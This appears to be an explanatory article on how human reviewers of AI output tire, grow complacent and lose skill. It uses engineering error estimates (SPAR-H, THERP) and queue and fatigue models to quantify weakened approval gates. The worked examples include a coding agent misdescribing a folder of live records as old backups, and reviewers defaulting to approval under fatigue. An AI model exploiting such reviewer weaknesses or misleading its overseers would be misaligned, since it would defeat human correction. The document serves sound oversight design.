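# Human reliability over time in the oversight of AI systems

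## How AI safeguards depend on a person, and how that person's reliability declines

Human oversight of an AI system means having people monitor what it does and intervene when it goes wrong. Many AI safeguards depend on it. A hospital may let software read brain scans provided a radiologist checks the readings. A company may let an AI agent (a system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a file system or a browser) change the company's code provided a programmer approves the riskier steps. The radiologist and the programmer are both reviewers, meaning people who must judge an AI system's output, action or risk before or after it takes effect.

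Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. They measure its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe, so a reviewer who sits at the screen but misses the errors is not effective. The safeguard therefore depends on how well the reviewer is performing at the time, and a person who catches errors on the first morning may miss them at the end of a long shift, or after three years in which software has done most of the work.

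The concern goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) restate the irony that the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skill and grasp of the situation fade, leaving the operator least prepared when intervention matters most. They think this is now happening to people who supervise AI agents. Theirs is a position paper that argues from other people's findings, so it gives good reasons to expect a decline but does not measure its size.

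### Three places where a safeguard ends at a person

The simplest arrangement is a risk assessment that a named person must judge and sign. The *Map* guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes one version, in which an organisation maps an AI system's risks, makes a "go/no-go" decision about deploying it, and documents who is accountable. The same arrangement exists for single cases. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, began using the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) to sort suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. An officer then decided whether to charge the suspect or release them onto a rehabilitation programme. *TechDispatch #2/2025*, a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), reports that officers frequently followed the tool's recommendation, and treats this as a classic case of undue deference.

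It may well have been, but frequent agreement is weak evidence, because officers who think for themselves will also often agree with a tool that is often right. To settle the matter, we would need to know how officers behaved when the score was wrong. The safeguard depends on officers recognizing those cases, so an officer who sees "moderate" on the screen must be able to form an independent view of the suspect and then act on it.

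Escalation means passing a case from an automated system, or from a junior person, to someone with authority to decide it. The EDPS sketches a welfare system that processes benefit claims and hands the unclear ones to a human, for instance where income records conflict with the income a claimant declared, or where a claimant's hardship is undocumented. This design assumes that the software will identify unclear cases. The EDPS warns that it often will not, because a system can register high uncertainty and still carry on unless its designers built in a rule for handing over. The design also assumes that the caseworker can resolve the cases handed over. Bainbridge's irony applies here, since the caseworker now sees only the hard claims and no longer handles the routine ones, on which people usually learn the rules and stay familiar with them.

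Escalation from one person to another also depends on the person who reviews the decisions. Gaube and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for detecting bleeding in head scans. Front-line radiologists or emergency doctors use the tool, and a senior radiologist audits their decisions. The senior radiologist needs the skill to spot a wrong reading, time set aside for the audit, and a way to reach the front-line doctors.

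The newest arrangement is bounded autonomy, in which an agent acts alone within set limits and needs a person's approval to go beyond them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a "harness", the software that turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back. The limits are set in the harness, which can include approval gates, where the agent pauses until a person allows or refuses the next action. For example, a developer might let a coding agent read files and run tests freely but require approval before it deletes anything.

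Mitchell and colleagues list what a developer must do to approve an agent's step carefully: judge the step as an expert would, foresee what it might break, follow the agent's longer plan, and remember what the agent has done so far. The developer also wants the job finished, and stopping to approve steps delays it. Research they cite found experienced developers treating an agent's stated plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assuming that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. They also describe developers relying too much on agents for work just outside their own expertise, such as when using an unfamiliar programming language.

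The reviewer's job differs between these cases. Gaube and colleagues distinguish handover, where a person takes over a task the system cannot do, from error detection, where a person must notice that the system has done a task badly. The welfare caseworker gets a handover, with a signal that something needs attention, while the Durham officer got no signal. The developer may start to ignore the signals because they come so often.

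### Hours, weeks and years

Reviewers get worse in several ways, and the ways run on different clocks.

Over minutes to hours, people tire and their attention drifts. The longer they spend on a monitoring task, the worse they get at detecting rare events, an effect called the vigilance decrement. Users of AI agents complain of a related problem that Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve after enough prompts. Rest or a change of task should undo most of these effects.

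When automation works reliably for days or weeks, people check it less. This is called automation complacency. It happens even to people who aren't tired, and sleep doesn't fix it. A caseworker who has checked two hundred of the system's summaries against the underlying files and found every one accurate has a reason to skip checking the next one. Because each skipped check is reasonable on its own, good intentions do little to prevent complacency.

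Over months to years, people lose skills they no longer practice because automation has taken over the work. This loss is called deskilling. A deskilled reviewer can be rested and conscientious, examine a case carefully, and still miss what is wrong with it, so the remedy would have to be practice.

(The scales are rough, and the processes overlap. A reviewer who has lost some skill probably finds each case more effortful, and so may tire sooner.)

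People often confuse complacency, which is a way of working, with automation bias, which is the error of following a system's wrong advice or missing what it fails to flag. Either can occur without the other. The EDPS summarises an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with an AI system's suggested ratings beside them. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell markedly among both experienced and novice readers. An effect psychologists call anchoring could explain the drop even if the radiologists were still examining the images. Seeing an answer before forming one's own pulls judgement towards it, and this can happen on the first case. A caseworker who no longer opens the files, by contrast, is complacent even in a week when the system makes no mistakes, though the complacency will not be visible in that week's results.

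Losing a skill can also be confused with never having had it. Mitchell and colleagues note that people who learn a job alongside an AI agent may never develop the foundational skills they would need to take over from it. A radiologist who read scans unaided for twenty years and a trainee who has always had the software could fail the same test, but the radiologist may need a refresher, while the trainee needs to learn the skill for the first time. A study that compares users of a tool with non-users at a single point in time cannot show whether the users lost a skill or never had it, because showing deskilling requires an earlier measurement.

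The useful measurement in either case is unaided performance, which is how well a person does the task without automated help. Measuring this also helps distinguish deskilling from complacency. Suppose a reviewer approves incorrect AI readings at work. If she reads the same scans well without the AI, she still has the skill but isn't using it, which is complacency. If she also reads them badly without the AI, and used to read such scans well, she has lost the skill, which is deskilling.

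### Measuring a reviewer

Two rates describe a reviewer's performance. The detection rate is the share of real errors or dangerous actions the reviewer catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable cases the reviewer rejects. Neither rate is informative alone, since a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect detection rate.

Signal detection theory, a standard tool of experimental psychology, turns the pair into two other quantities that say more about causes. Imagine that each case gives the reviewer some amount of evidence of danger. Acceptable cases give varying amounts, in a bell curve around a low average. Dangerous cases give varying amounts around a higher average, with the same spread. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages, counted in standard deviations. It expresses how well the reviewer tells bad cases from good ones,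 apart from any leaning towards yes or no. The criterion is how much evidence the reviewer requires before calling a case bad. In symbols,

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. The criterion, measured from the average of the acceptable cases, is −z(false-alarm rate). (Many papers measure it from the midpoint between the two averages instead, which changes the number and not the idea.)

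Here is an invented reviewer facing 1,100 actions by an agent, of which 100 are dangerous and 1,000 acceptable.

| State of the reviewer | Dangerous actions caught (of 100) | Acceptable actions refused (of 1,000) | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh and in practice | 90 | 100 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Readier to approve | 50 | 5 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Less able to tell | 50 | 100 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

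The reviewers in the lower two rows have the same detection rate, 50%, and let the same number of dangerous actions through. The reviewer who has become readier to approve can still tell dangerous actions from safe ones as well as before, but now needs stronger evidence to object. Changing the incentives or reminding this reviewer of what is at stake might lower that threshold. Neither will do much for the reviewer who can no longer tell the cases apart.

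You can't tell from an approval log alone whether a reviewer has become readier to approve. The fresh reviewer approves about 83% of all actions and the readier one 95%, but the rate would also rise if the agent had become safer. The same limitation applies to the approval rates companies publish for their coding agents. Measuring a reviewer's detection rate requires knowing independently which cases were bad. One way to do this is to hide known mistakes, called seeded errors, among ordinary cases.

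### How much gets through

A little arithmetic shows why the reviewer's condition matters so much. Suppose an agent attempts D dangerous actions. The system escalates a share s of them to a reviewer, whose detection rate is r. The actions that never reach the reviewer number D(1 − s), and all of them go ahead. Of the Ds that do reach the reviewer, a share 1 − r goes ahead as well. The total that gets through is

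D[(1 − s) + s(1 − r)],

which simplifies to D(1 − sr).

Suppose an escalation system sends a human reviewer 95 of every 100 dangerous actions. If the reviewer catches 90% of those, 5 actions bypass review and the reviewer misses 9.5, so 14.5 go ahead. If the reviewer's detection rate falls to 50%, the reviewer misses 47.5 and the total rises to 52.5. Escalating every dangerous action would then reduce the total by only 2.5, to 50, while restoring the reviewer's detection rate to 90% would reduce it by 38.

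The formula makes the arrangement look more reliable than it is. It treats r as fixed when s changes. But the easy way to raise s is to escalate on weaker suspicion, which also sends the reviewer many more acceptable cases, and the extra load may lower r. Reid and colleagues describe a version of this risk in systems with many interacting agents, where oversight can saturate faster than people can intervene. The formula also assumes that the reviewer's refusal stops the action. The EDPS cites a counterexample from 2020, when Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades. Ofqual set up an external advisory group but gave it no power to change how the algorithm was applied, so the group's r was effectively zero, however good its judgement.

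### What the EU AI Act and NIST require of the person

European law recognises that reviewers are fallible. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must supply each system in a form that enables reviewers to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Reviewers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, a term the article itself uses.

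The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Cabral (2025) reads this as calling for deeper and more specialised knowledge than the general AI literacy expected of staff under the Act. A 2026 amendment widened that gap by stating that the literacy duty does not oblige an organisation to guarantee any particular level of literacy in any individual.

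Neither article specifies how to maintain competence, whether through refresher training, retesting or a minimum amount of unaided practice. The duty is arguably continuous anyway, since Article 26 requires overseers who *have* the competence, and a deployer whose overseers have lost it would be in breach. I find that reading natural, but it gives the deployer no way to notice the loss. The closest thing to a record is the system's automatic logs, which must be kept for at least six months, a short period for tracing a skill that fades over years.

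Article 14 goes further for remote biometric identification, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If two reviewers each catch half of the errors and miss them independently, both will miss only a quarter, and the 52.5 in the example above drops to about 29. But if both defer to the same confident-looking match, they miss the same errors and most of that gain disappears. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on providers' duties and so does not deal adequately with design and working context as causes of automation bias.

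None of these duties applies yet. The amending regulation of July 2026, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's page *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moved the start date of both articles to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The 2027 date applies to benefit decisions and police assessments of reoffending risk, and the 2028 date to most diagnostic software. Ordinary coding agents are on neither list. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

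The standards bodies and the European Commission still have time to fill in the detail. A company that follows the EU's harmonised technical standards is presumed to comply with the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had by then published only one of these standards, on quality management. The Commission also has to issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26.

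The NIST AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, but it comes somewhat closer to addressing the problem of competence. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) lists outcomes for an organisation to reach, including risk management training for staff, executive responsibility for decisions about AI risk, and policies that set out who oversees what. Under Map 3.4, the organisation should have processes for operator and practitioner proficiency that are "defined, assessed, and documented", which at least implies a test. NIST's suggestions for generative AI, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MAP-3*, include certification programmes that test proficiency, and continual tracking of how people and AI perform together.

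An organisation that did all of this would have a fair chance of noticing a decline. But the framework does not specify how often to retest or how much practice to require, whereas regulators of airline pilots and reactor operators set practice requirements to guard against such a decline. NIST is revising the framework.

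## Human error estimates in engineering risk assessment

For about half a century, engineers who assess nuclear reactors and chemical plants have estimated how often people fail, because some safeguards rely on people. The central quantity in their field, human reliability analysis, is the human error probability, an estimate of the chance that a person fails at a specified task. The same calculations can show how the reliability of an AI safeguard changes when its human reviewer is tired or out of practice.

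In an invented example, the control on a chemical tank's inlet pump fails once in ten years, and an operator then has ten minutes to answer an alarm and close a valve. An analyst defines the operator's failure as a valve still open after ten minutes, looks up a base probability for that type of task, and multiplies it by "performance-shaping factors" for conditions such as time pressure or poor instruments. The analyst then enters the result in an event tree, a diagram that starts from the fault and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works. If the alarm fails 1% of the time and the operator 2%, the tank overflows in about 3% of pump faults (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02), or once in roughly 340 years. If the operator fails half the time, the tank overflows about once in 20 years.

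Many of the base probabilities come from the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Swain and Guttmann (1980) set out this method for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. They drew on reactor and simulator data, industrial and military records, experiments with artificial tasks, and expert opinion. They considered the values good enough to compare arrangements within a plant and to make "gross comparisons among plants".

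### One escalation, worked through SPAR-H

The NRC uses a shorter method called SPAR-H. Gertman, Blackman and colleagues wrote its manual, *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method* (NUREG/CR-6883), in 2005. Later NRC guidance divides the analysis into five steps: deciding whether the task involves diagnosis, action or both; rating the performance-shaping factors; calculating the modified probability; accounting for dependence on earlier failures; and applying a minimum value.

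Diagnosis means working out what is going on and what to do about it, and it has a base error probability of 0.01. Action means carrying out the decision, and its base is 0.001. SPAR-H has eight performance-shaping factors. The four that bear most directly on the reviewer's condition and the pressure of the moment have these multipliers in the manual's worksheets for a reactor at power:

| Factor | Better than nominal | Nominal | Worse than nominal | Worst |
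|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness for duty | none | 1 | Degraded: 5 | Unfit: certain failure |
| Experience and training | High: 0.5 | 1 | Low: 10 for diagnosis, 3 for action | none |
| Stress | none | 1 | High: 2 | Extreme: 5 |
| Available time | Extra: 0.1; far more than needed: 0.01 | 1 | Barely adequate: 10 | Inadequate: certain failure |

The other four factors are complexity, procedures, work processes, and the design of the displays and controls.

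Suppose a coding agent pauses at an approval gate and asks to delete a folder that it describes as old backups, but the folder holds live customer records. The reviewer has to work out that the description is wrong (diagnosis) and then refuse the request (action). If the reviewer fails, the deletion goes ahead.

In SPAR-H, a rested reviewer in regular practice, with every factor nominal, has a 0.01 probability of failing at diagnosis and a 0.001 probability of failing at action. The method adds the two to get 0.011, or about one failure per 90 dangerous requests.

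The manual gives fatigue from long duty hours as an example of degraded fitness, so a tired reviewer gets that multiplier, which is 5. If the reviewer is also out of practice, the nearest match is low experience, which multiplies the error probability by 10 for diagnosis and by 3 for action. The results are 0.01 × 5 × 10 = 0.5 for diagnosis and 0.001 × 5 × 3 = 0.015 for action. The total is 0.515, so this reviewer approves about half of the dangerous requests.

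| Reviewer | Diagnosis fails | Action fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rested, in practice | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| Tired, in practice | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.055 |
| Rested, out of practice | 0.10 | 0.003 | 0.103 |
| Tired, out of practice | 0.50 | 0.015 | 0.515 |

(With 95 of every 100 dangerous actions reaching the reviewer, as in the earlier example, the number that go ahead rises from about 6 to about 54.)

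A deadline makes things worse still. If the tired, out-of-practice reviewer has barely enough time to investigate, the diagnosis multiplier becomes 5 × 10 × 10 = 500, and 500 times 0.01 is 5, which cannot be a probability. The manual has a correction for cases where three or more factors are worse than nominal. With N for the base probability and C for the combined multiplier,

adjusted probability = NC / (N(C − 1) + 1).

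Here that comes to 5/5.99, or about 0.83.

The figures depend heavily on how the analyst rates the reviewer's experience. The manual describes low experience as less than six months, which fits a newcomer much better than a programmer with fifteen years' experience who has let an agent write all the code for the last two. An analyst could reasonably rate that programmer's experience as nominal. That one change would reduce the tired programmer's total almost tenfold, from 0.515 to 0.055.

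The multipliers' origin is another reason not to take them too literally. In *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, Boring and Blackman (2007) noted that the manual does not clearly explain where they came from, and traced most of them to THERP. So the fatigue multiplier of 5 does not come from an experiment in which tired operators made five times as many mistakes at this kind of task.

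### Why a second reviewer adds less than multiplication suggests

An obvious response to a weak reviewer is to add another. If each misses a dangerous action with probability 0.1 and they miss independently, both miss it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. (The THERP handbook uses 0.1 for someone who routinely checks another person's work against written materials, so the figure isn't especially gloomy.)

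Two people who work together often miss the same errors, though, because they share the same training, trust the same instrument, or assume that a colleague has already looked. THERP handles this with five levels of dependence. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, reproduce the equations, which are numbers 10-14 to 10-18 in the 1983 edition of the handbook, and show that all five are cases of one formula. Let k be the probability that the second person fails when working independently, and let a be the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. Then

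P(second fails, given that the first failed) = a + (1 − a)k.

In words, a share a of the first person's failures carries over automatically, and the second person has an ordinary chance with the rest. At high dependence a is one half, and the formula becomes the handbook's (1 + k)/2. For two reviewers who each miss 10%:

| Dependence | Value of a | Second misses what the first missed | Both miss |
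|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 10% | 1% |
| Low | 1/20 | 14.5% | 1.45% |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 22.9% | 2.3% |
| High | 1/2 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

Under high dependence, the second reviewer can never catch more than half of what the first one missed. Suppose the tired, out-of-practice reviewer from the worked example is paired with a rested colleague in full practice. If the two are independent, about 0.6% of dangerous requests get past both (0.515 × 0.011). If dependence is high, 26% do.

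The choice of level therefore matters a great deal, but the evidence for the levels is thin. Yang and Park point out that the handbook gave no documented basis for the values of a and recommended revising them as data came in, yet analysts have used them unchanged for over forty years. They tried to estimate a from the errors of student operators who ran a simulated reactor start-up. For the eight pairs of actions they list, the estimates ran from 20% to 100%. But each estimate rests on only one or two runs in which a student failed both actions, and one of the 100% estimates comes from a single student. At most, these results show that dependence varies a lot between pairs of tasks.

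SPAR-H uses the same equations. The analyst picks the level based on whether the same crew performs both tasks, whether the tasks are close together in time and place, and whether new cues appear in between. For two people reviewing an AI agent, new cues probably matter most. If both read the agent's own summary of the folder, one misleading sentence can lead both to the same mistake, even if they work in different offices and never speak. A second reviewer who opens the folder has evidence that the first reviewer lacked.

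New information can help a crew recover from an earlier failure, as real crews showed in a simulated emergency in NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014). The crews had to start a backup method of cooling the reactor. Some failed to do so before the steam generators boiled dry, but all of those crews succeeded before the core would have been damaged. Most analysts had used THERP-based dependence to predict how often a crew that had failed once would fail again, and their predictions were too pessimistic. The study attributed this to judging dependence by fixed features, such as whether it was the same crew in the same place, when the condition of the plant and the information reaching the crew were changing. The NRC has since developed a dependence model, published in 2021, that considers how the first failure changes the circumstances of later actions.

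### How the estimates compare with real crews

The same study is the most direct test of these methods. Fourteen licensed crews each worked through four emergencies in a full-scale reactor simulator at Halden in Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts produced fourteen sets of predictions for fifteen possible failures, without knowing how the crews had done. The staff who analysed the crews' performance had not seen the predictions either.

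The teams gave widely different probabilities for the same failure, even though the organisers had supplied detailed scenarios and strict definitions. *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* reports a spread of close to three orders of magnitude. Many analyses also got the order of difficulty wrong, which makes them less reliable even for the modest use Swain and Guttmann had in mind, comparing two arrangements to see which is worse. No method consistently overestimated the probability of failure, so a risk assessor cannot treat any one method's estimate as an upper limit.

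Some of the largest prediction errors were on the hardest tasks, where several analyses were too optimistic. In the simple version of one scenario, all fourteen crews identified and isolated a ruptured steam generator. In the harder version, the radiation readings that would normally point to the rupture had failed, and seven of the fourteen crews did not complete the task. The NRC attributed the optimism partly to analysts who ignored diagnosis because they assumed written emergency procedures would lead any trained crew to the right answer. Other analysts identified the problems the crews would face but did not raise their estimated probabilities of failure to match.

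Fourteen crews are enough to show that an estimate for a hard task is badly wrong, but too few to confirm a low estimate. If all fourteen succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 19%, since at that rate there is about a 5% chance that no crew fails. That result cannot distinguish SPAR-H's estimate of 0.011 from one ten times larger.

The Halden study did not set out to test whether two analysts using the same method would agree, although two of its fourteen analyses used SPAR-H. It found that teams disagreed about which performance-shaping factors mattered and how strongly to rate them, and that most methods gave little guidance on either point. The NRC ran a follow-on study at a US plant simulator to address such gaps, and its conclusions largely agreed with those from Halden. *Assessment of HRA method predictions against operating crew performance* (Liao, Forester and colleagues,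 2019) covers both studies and compares predictions within each method as well as between methods. Better guidance might narrow the disagreement, but *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists scarce data and reliance on expert judgement among the field's persistent limits.

### Moving the numbers to AI oversight

Engineers have started to consider these methods for people who supervise automated systems remotely. Neurohr, Saager and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers*, include THERP among the candidate methods for assessing operators on shore who monitor automated ships. They also found that few risk studies of such ships consider the shore centre. Reviewing AI output differs even more from control-room work, and the error estimates apply less well to it in several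 ways.

SPAR-H rates a person's state at one moment. An analyst could repeat the calculation for each month of a reviewer's career, but the method has no term for hours on shift or months without practice, so the analyst would need other information to decide when "nominal" experience becomes "low". The THERP handbook does address change over time. It includes a table in which an inspector who walks past the same fault every day becomes less likely to notice it each time, and a graph, labelled "hypothetical", of how well people retain emergency skills with and without practice.

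Complacency is harder to represent in SPAR-H. If a rested caseworker has years of experience but no longer opens the files, an analyst would probably rate experience as high and halve the error probability, to 0.0055. A more alert analyst might apply a penalty under fitness for duty, where the manual mentions inappropriate overconfidence, but only if they knew the caseworker had stopped opening the files.

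The tasks also differ. In a reactor emergency, the crew usually has an alarm to signal that something is wrong and a written procedure for where to look. A reviewer of AI output may have neither, and the error may come with a fluent explanation of why it is correct. The closest match to this situation in SPAR-H is the multiplier of 50 for missing or misleading instruments. Applied to the rested, practised reviewer, it raises the chance of a failed diagnosis from 0.01 to 0.5. Half of the Halden crews also failed when their radiation readings were wrong or missing, but with fourteen crews and one scenario, that agreement could easily be luck. SPAR-H has another multiplier of 50 for a missing procedure. An analyst who applied both would get 25, which is impossible for a probability and suggests that the task lies outside the range the method was built for.

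An error probability also counts only misses, so the calculation leaves out false alarms and the work they hold up.

Defenders of these methods reasonably reply that leaving the human error probability out of a risk assessment amounts to setting it at zero. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island reactor in 1979, the physicist Harold Lewis argued in *Scientific American*, in a passage quoted in a document held by the NRC, that regulators need a measure of risk "on as quantitative a basis as the expert community can provide". A company that counts every escalated action as safe is assuming a perfect reviewer, and even a crude SPAR-H estimate is probably more accurate than that assumption.

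The reply justifies making the estimate, but not relying on a single value. In the worked example, a developer could try both 0.01 and 0.5 as the reviewer's error probability and see whether the remaining safeguards, such as a recoverable backup of the folder, keep the harm tolerable at both values. If they do, the exact figure hardly matters. If the design is safe only at 0.01, the developer needs to measure the reviewers' error rate, because a multiplier table can't establish that it is that low.

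The most useful part of estimating human error may come before any calculation. At Halden, analysts who asked how a crew might fail, and what would lead it to fail in that way, often anticipated what the crews did, even when their probability estimates were no better than anyone else's. In one scenario with faulty water-level readings, the crews were so absorbed in the procedure for restoring the water supply that they did not question the readings. This gives AI developers reason to ask what else a reviewer is busy with when an agent's request arrives.

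## Models of a reviewer who tires as escalations accumulate

SPAR-H treats the reviewer's condition as fixed, but each escalated request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. Mathematical models of this effect show that escalating more actions can cause a system to catch fewer dangerous ones.

Suppose software ranks an agent's actions by risk and escalates the ℓ riskiest. Let D(ℓ) be the number of dangerous actions among them, and r(ℓ) the reviewer's average detection rate at that load. Then

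catches = D(ℓ) × r(ℓ).

Raising ℓ can only increase D, but it may reduce r. Moving from a load ℓ₁ to a larger load ℓ₂ increases the catches only if

D(ℓ₂) / D(ℓ₁) > r(ℓ₁) / r(ℓ₂).

For a small increase in load, this means that D must grow by a larger percentage than r shrinks. In an invented case, an agent takes 200 actions in a day and 10 of them are dangerous:

| Actions escalated | Dangerous ones among them | Detection rate | Caught on average |
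|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 | 90% | 7.2 |
| 80 | 9 | 84% | 7.6 |
| 200 | 10 | 50% | 5.0 |

Escalating 80 actions instead of 50 increases the number of dangerous actions caught, because D, the number of dangerous actions escalated, rises by 12.5% while r, the share of them the reviewer catches, falls by about 7%. Escalating 200 instead of 80 sends the reviewer one more dangerous action but reduces the number caught by more than two. Escalating everything would catch more than escalating 50 only if the reviewer still caught more than 72% of the dangerous actions at full load.

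### A simulated approval gate

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, applied this reasoning to 125 actions that a coding agent might take. Turan labelled 42 of them safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block, and deliberately included many hard cases, such as disguised delete commands and harmless commands that look alarming. Fixed rules gave the clear cases a risk score and a language model scored the rest. Actions above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer, whose reliability at the ℓth review was

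r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

C is the reviewer's capacity. With C = 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20% at the 65th, and it stays there. Here r is the reliability at one position in the sequence, whereas r in the earlier formula is an average. Turan varied the threshold and recorded how many dangerous actions went ahead, either because the software allowed them or because the reviewer missed them.

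| Capacity C | Best escalation rate | Danger that gets through at the best rate | Danger that gets through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan counted the 83 actions labelled "approval" or "block" as dangerous. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 therefore lets about 35 of them through at the best escalation rate and about 47 at full escalation. Capacity makes more difference than the escalation rate. A reviewer with a capacity of 50 lets 39% through at full escalation, slightly fewer than a reviewer with a capacity of 25 does at the best rate. Sharing the work would also help. If the dangerous actions were spread evenly through the sequence, one reviewer with a capacity of 25 would miss about 52% of them at full escalation, while two such reviewers taking half the actions each would miss about 23%.

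Turan acknowledges that a best rate below 100% follows from the assumed fatigue curve. Nobody fitted the curve's slope or floor to data from real people. The curve also starts from a perfect reviewer, which is optimistic. In the test Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, people blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

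The 64% figure shouldn't be applied to a real system. Two thirds of the actions in Turan's paper count as dangerous, while a working agent's actions are presumably almost all harmless. Also, 52 of the 83 "dangerous" actions only needed approval, such as installing a software package. A careful reviewer might well allow an installation, so it isn't clear what it would mean to catch such an action.

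In the simulation, an extra escalation does harm only when the reviewer sees it before a dangerous action and is more tired when the dangerous one arrives. If the reviewer could take the riskiest cases first, adding safer ones at the end of the list would never reduce the catches. An approval gate rarely allows that, because the agent is waiting for an answer and its next request doesn't exist yet. The harm also depends on the software's scores being informative. If they were random, dangerous actions would be as common among the extra escalations as among the earlier ones, and escalating everything would be best even with a tired reviewer.

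### Limits that come from waiting

A backlog of other work is also a reason to escalate less. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer who never tires but has other tasks waiting. Each minute spent checking an AI output reduces the remaining risk of error by less than the minute before, and delays every task in the queue. Past some point, the harm from further delay outweighs the benefit of reducing errors, and that point comes sooner when the queue is busy.

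Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, derive the matching rule for escalation. A language model answers queries and reports a confidence level. If its answers at that level are right with probability h, and a wrong answer costs c, the system should escalate when

c(1 − h) > M,

where M is the cost of one more review, including the delay it causes to later cases. Suppose a wrong answer costs 100 and the model is right 95% of the time, so accepting its answer has an expected cost of 5. Escalating is worthwhile when the queue is short and M is 3. It stops being worthwhile when the queue grows and M reaches 8, although the query and the model's confidence haven't changed.

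Moderators on social platforms face this problem on a large scale. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) cite Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers. Platforms commonly send a post to a person when its harm score falls between two fixed thresholds. Lykouris and Weng argue against this because the numbers of posts and available reviewers fluctuate. They propose sending a post for review when the expected benefit exceeds the estimated harm from lengthening the queue.

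Several agents may also share one person. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, prove that no rule based on each agent's situation alone can always pick the right question for the person to answer first, because answering one agent delays the others. In their model, an agent with other work may do better by asking early, since it can keep working while it waits, so frequent questions don't necessarily waste the person's attention. Across 864 synthetic cases, their coordinated policy reduced costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three simpler rules.

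The human's answer is always correct in all of these queue models except *Queue & AI*, and accuracy does not fall with accumulated work in any of them. Overload delays cases in these models, whereas in Turan's model it causes wrong decisions. A company that found its system worked better with fewer escalations would therefore need to check whether overload had been causing delays or errors, because a backlog requires more reviewing hours, while a tired reviewer can keep missing things even when the queue is empty.

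### Learning to defer

Machine learning researchers study a more general version of the choice, called "learning to defer", in which a system learns to answer some cases itself and pass the rest to a human expert. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) made an early argument for dividing the work. They used photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors check for damage caused by diabetes. Doctors alone made errors on about 5.5% of the images and an algorithm alone on about 4%. Dividing the images between them reduced the error rate to about 3.5%.

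Part of that gain came from human effort. Raghu and colleagues treat human error as a function of the effort spent on a case, so automating the easy images leaves more effort for the hard ones. (In their data, more effort meant more doctors looking at the same image, so the result doesn't measure the effect of a rested doctor.)

The standard rule compares two probabilities. For a case x with correct answer y, let m be the expert's answer. The system should defer when

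P(m = y | x) ≥ the largest value of P(y = k | x) over all possible answers k.

The left side is the expert's chance of being right about this case, and the right side is the chance that the machine's best available answer is right. If the expert's chance is 90% and the machine's is 80%, the expert should take the case.

Most work in this field treats the expert's accuracy as constant. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, let it vary over time, writing it as Pₜ(mₜ = y | x), the expert's chance of being right about case x at time t. The system might send a scan to a radiologist at ten in the morning, when she would be right 90% of the time, but leave the same scan to the software at five, when she would be right 70% of the time. They point out that tracking time helps only if the expert's accuracy crosses the machine's. If the expert is better throughout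 the day, the system should defer all day, however much the expert declines.

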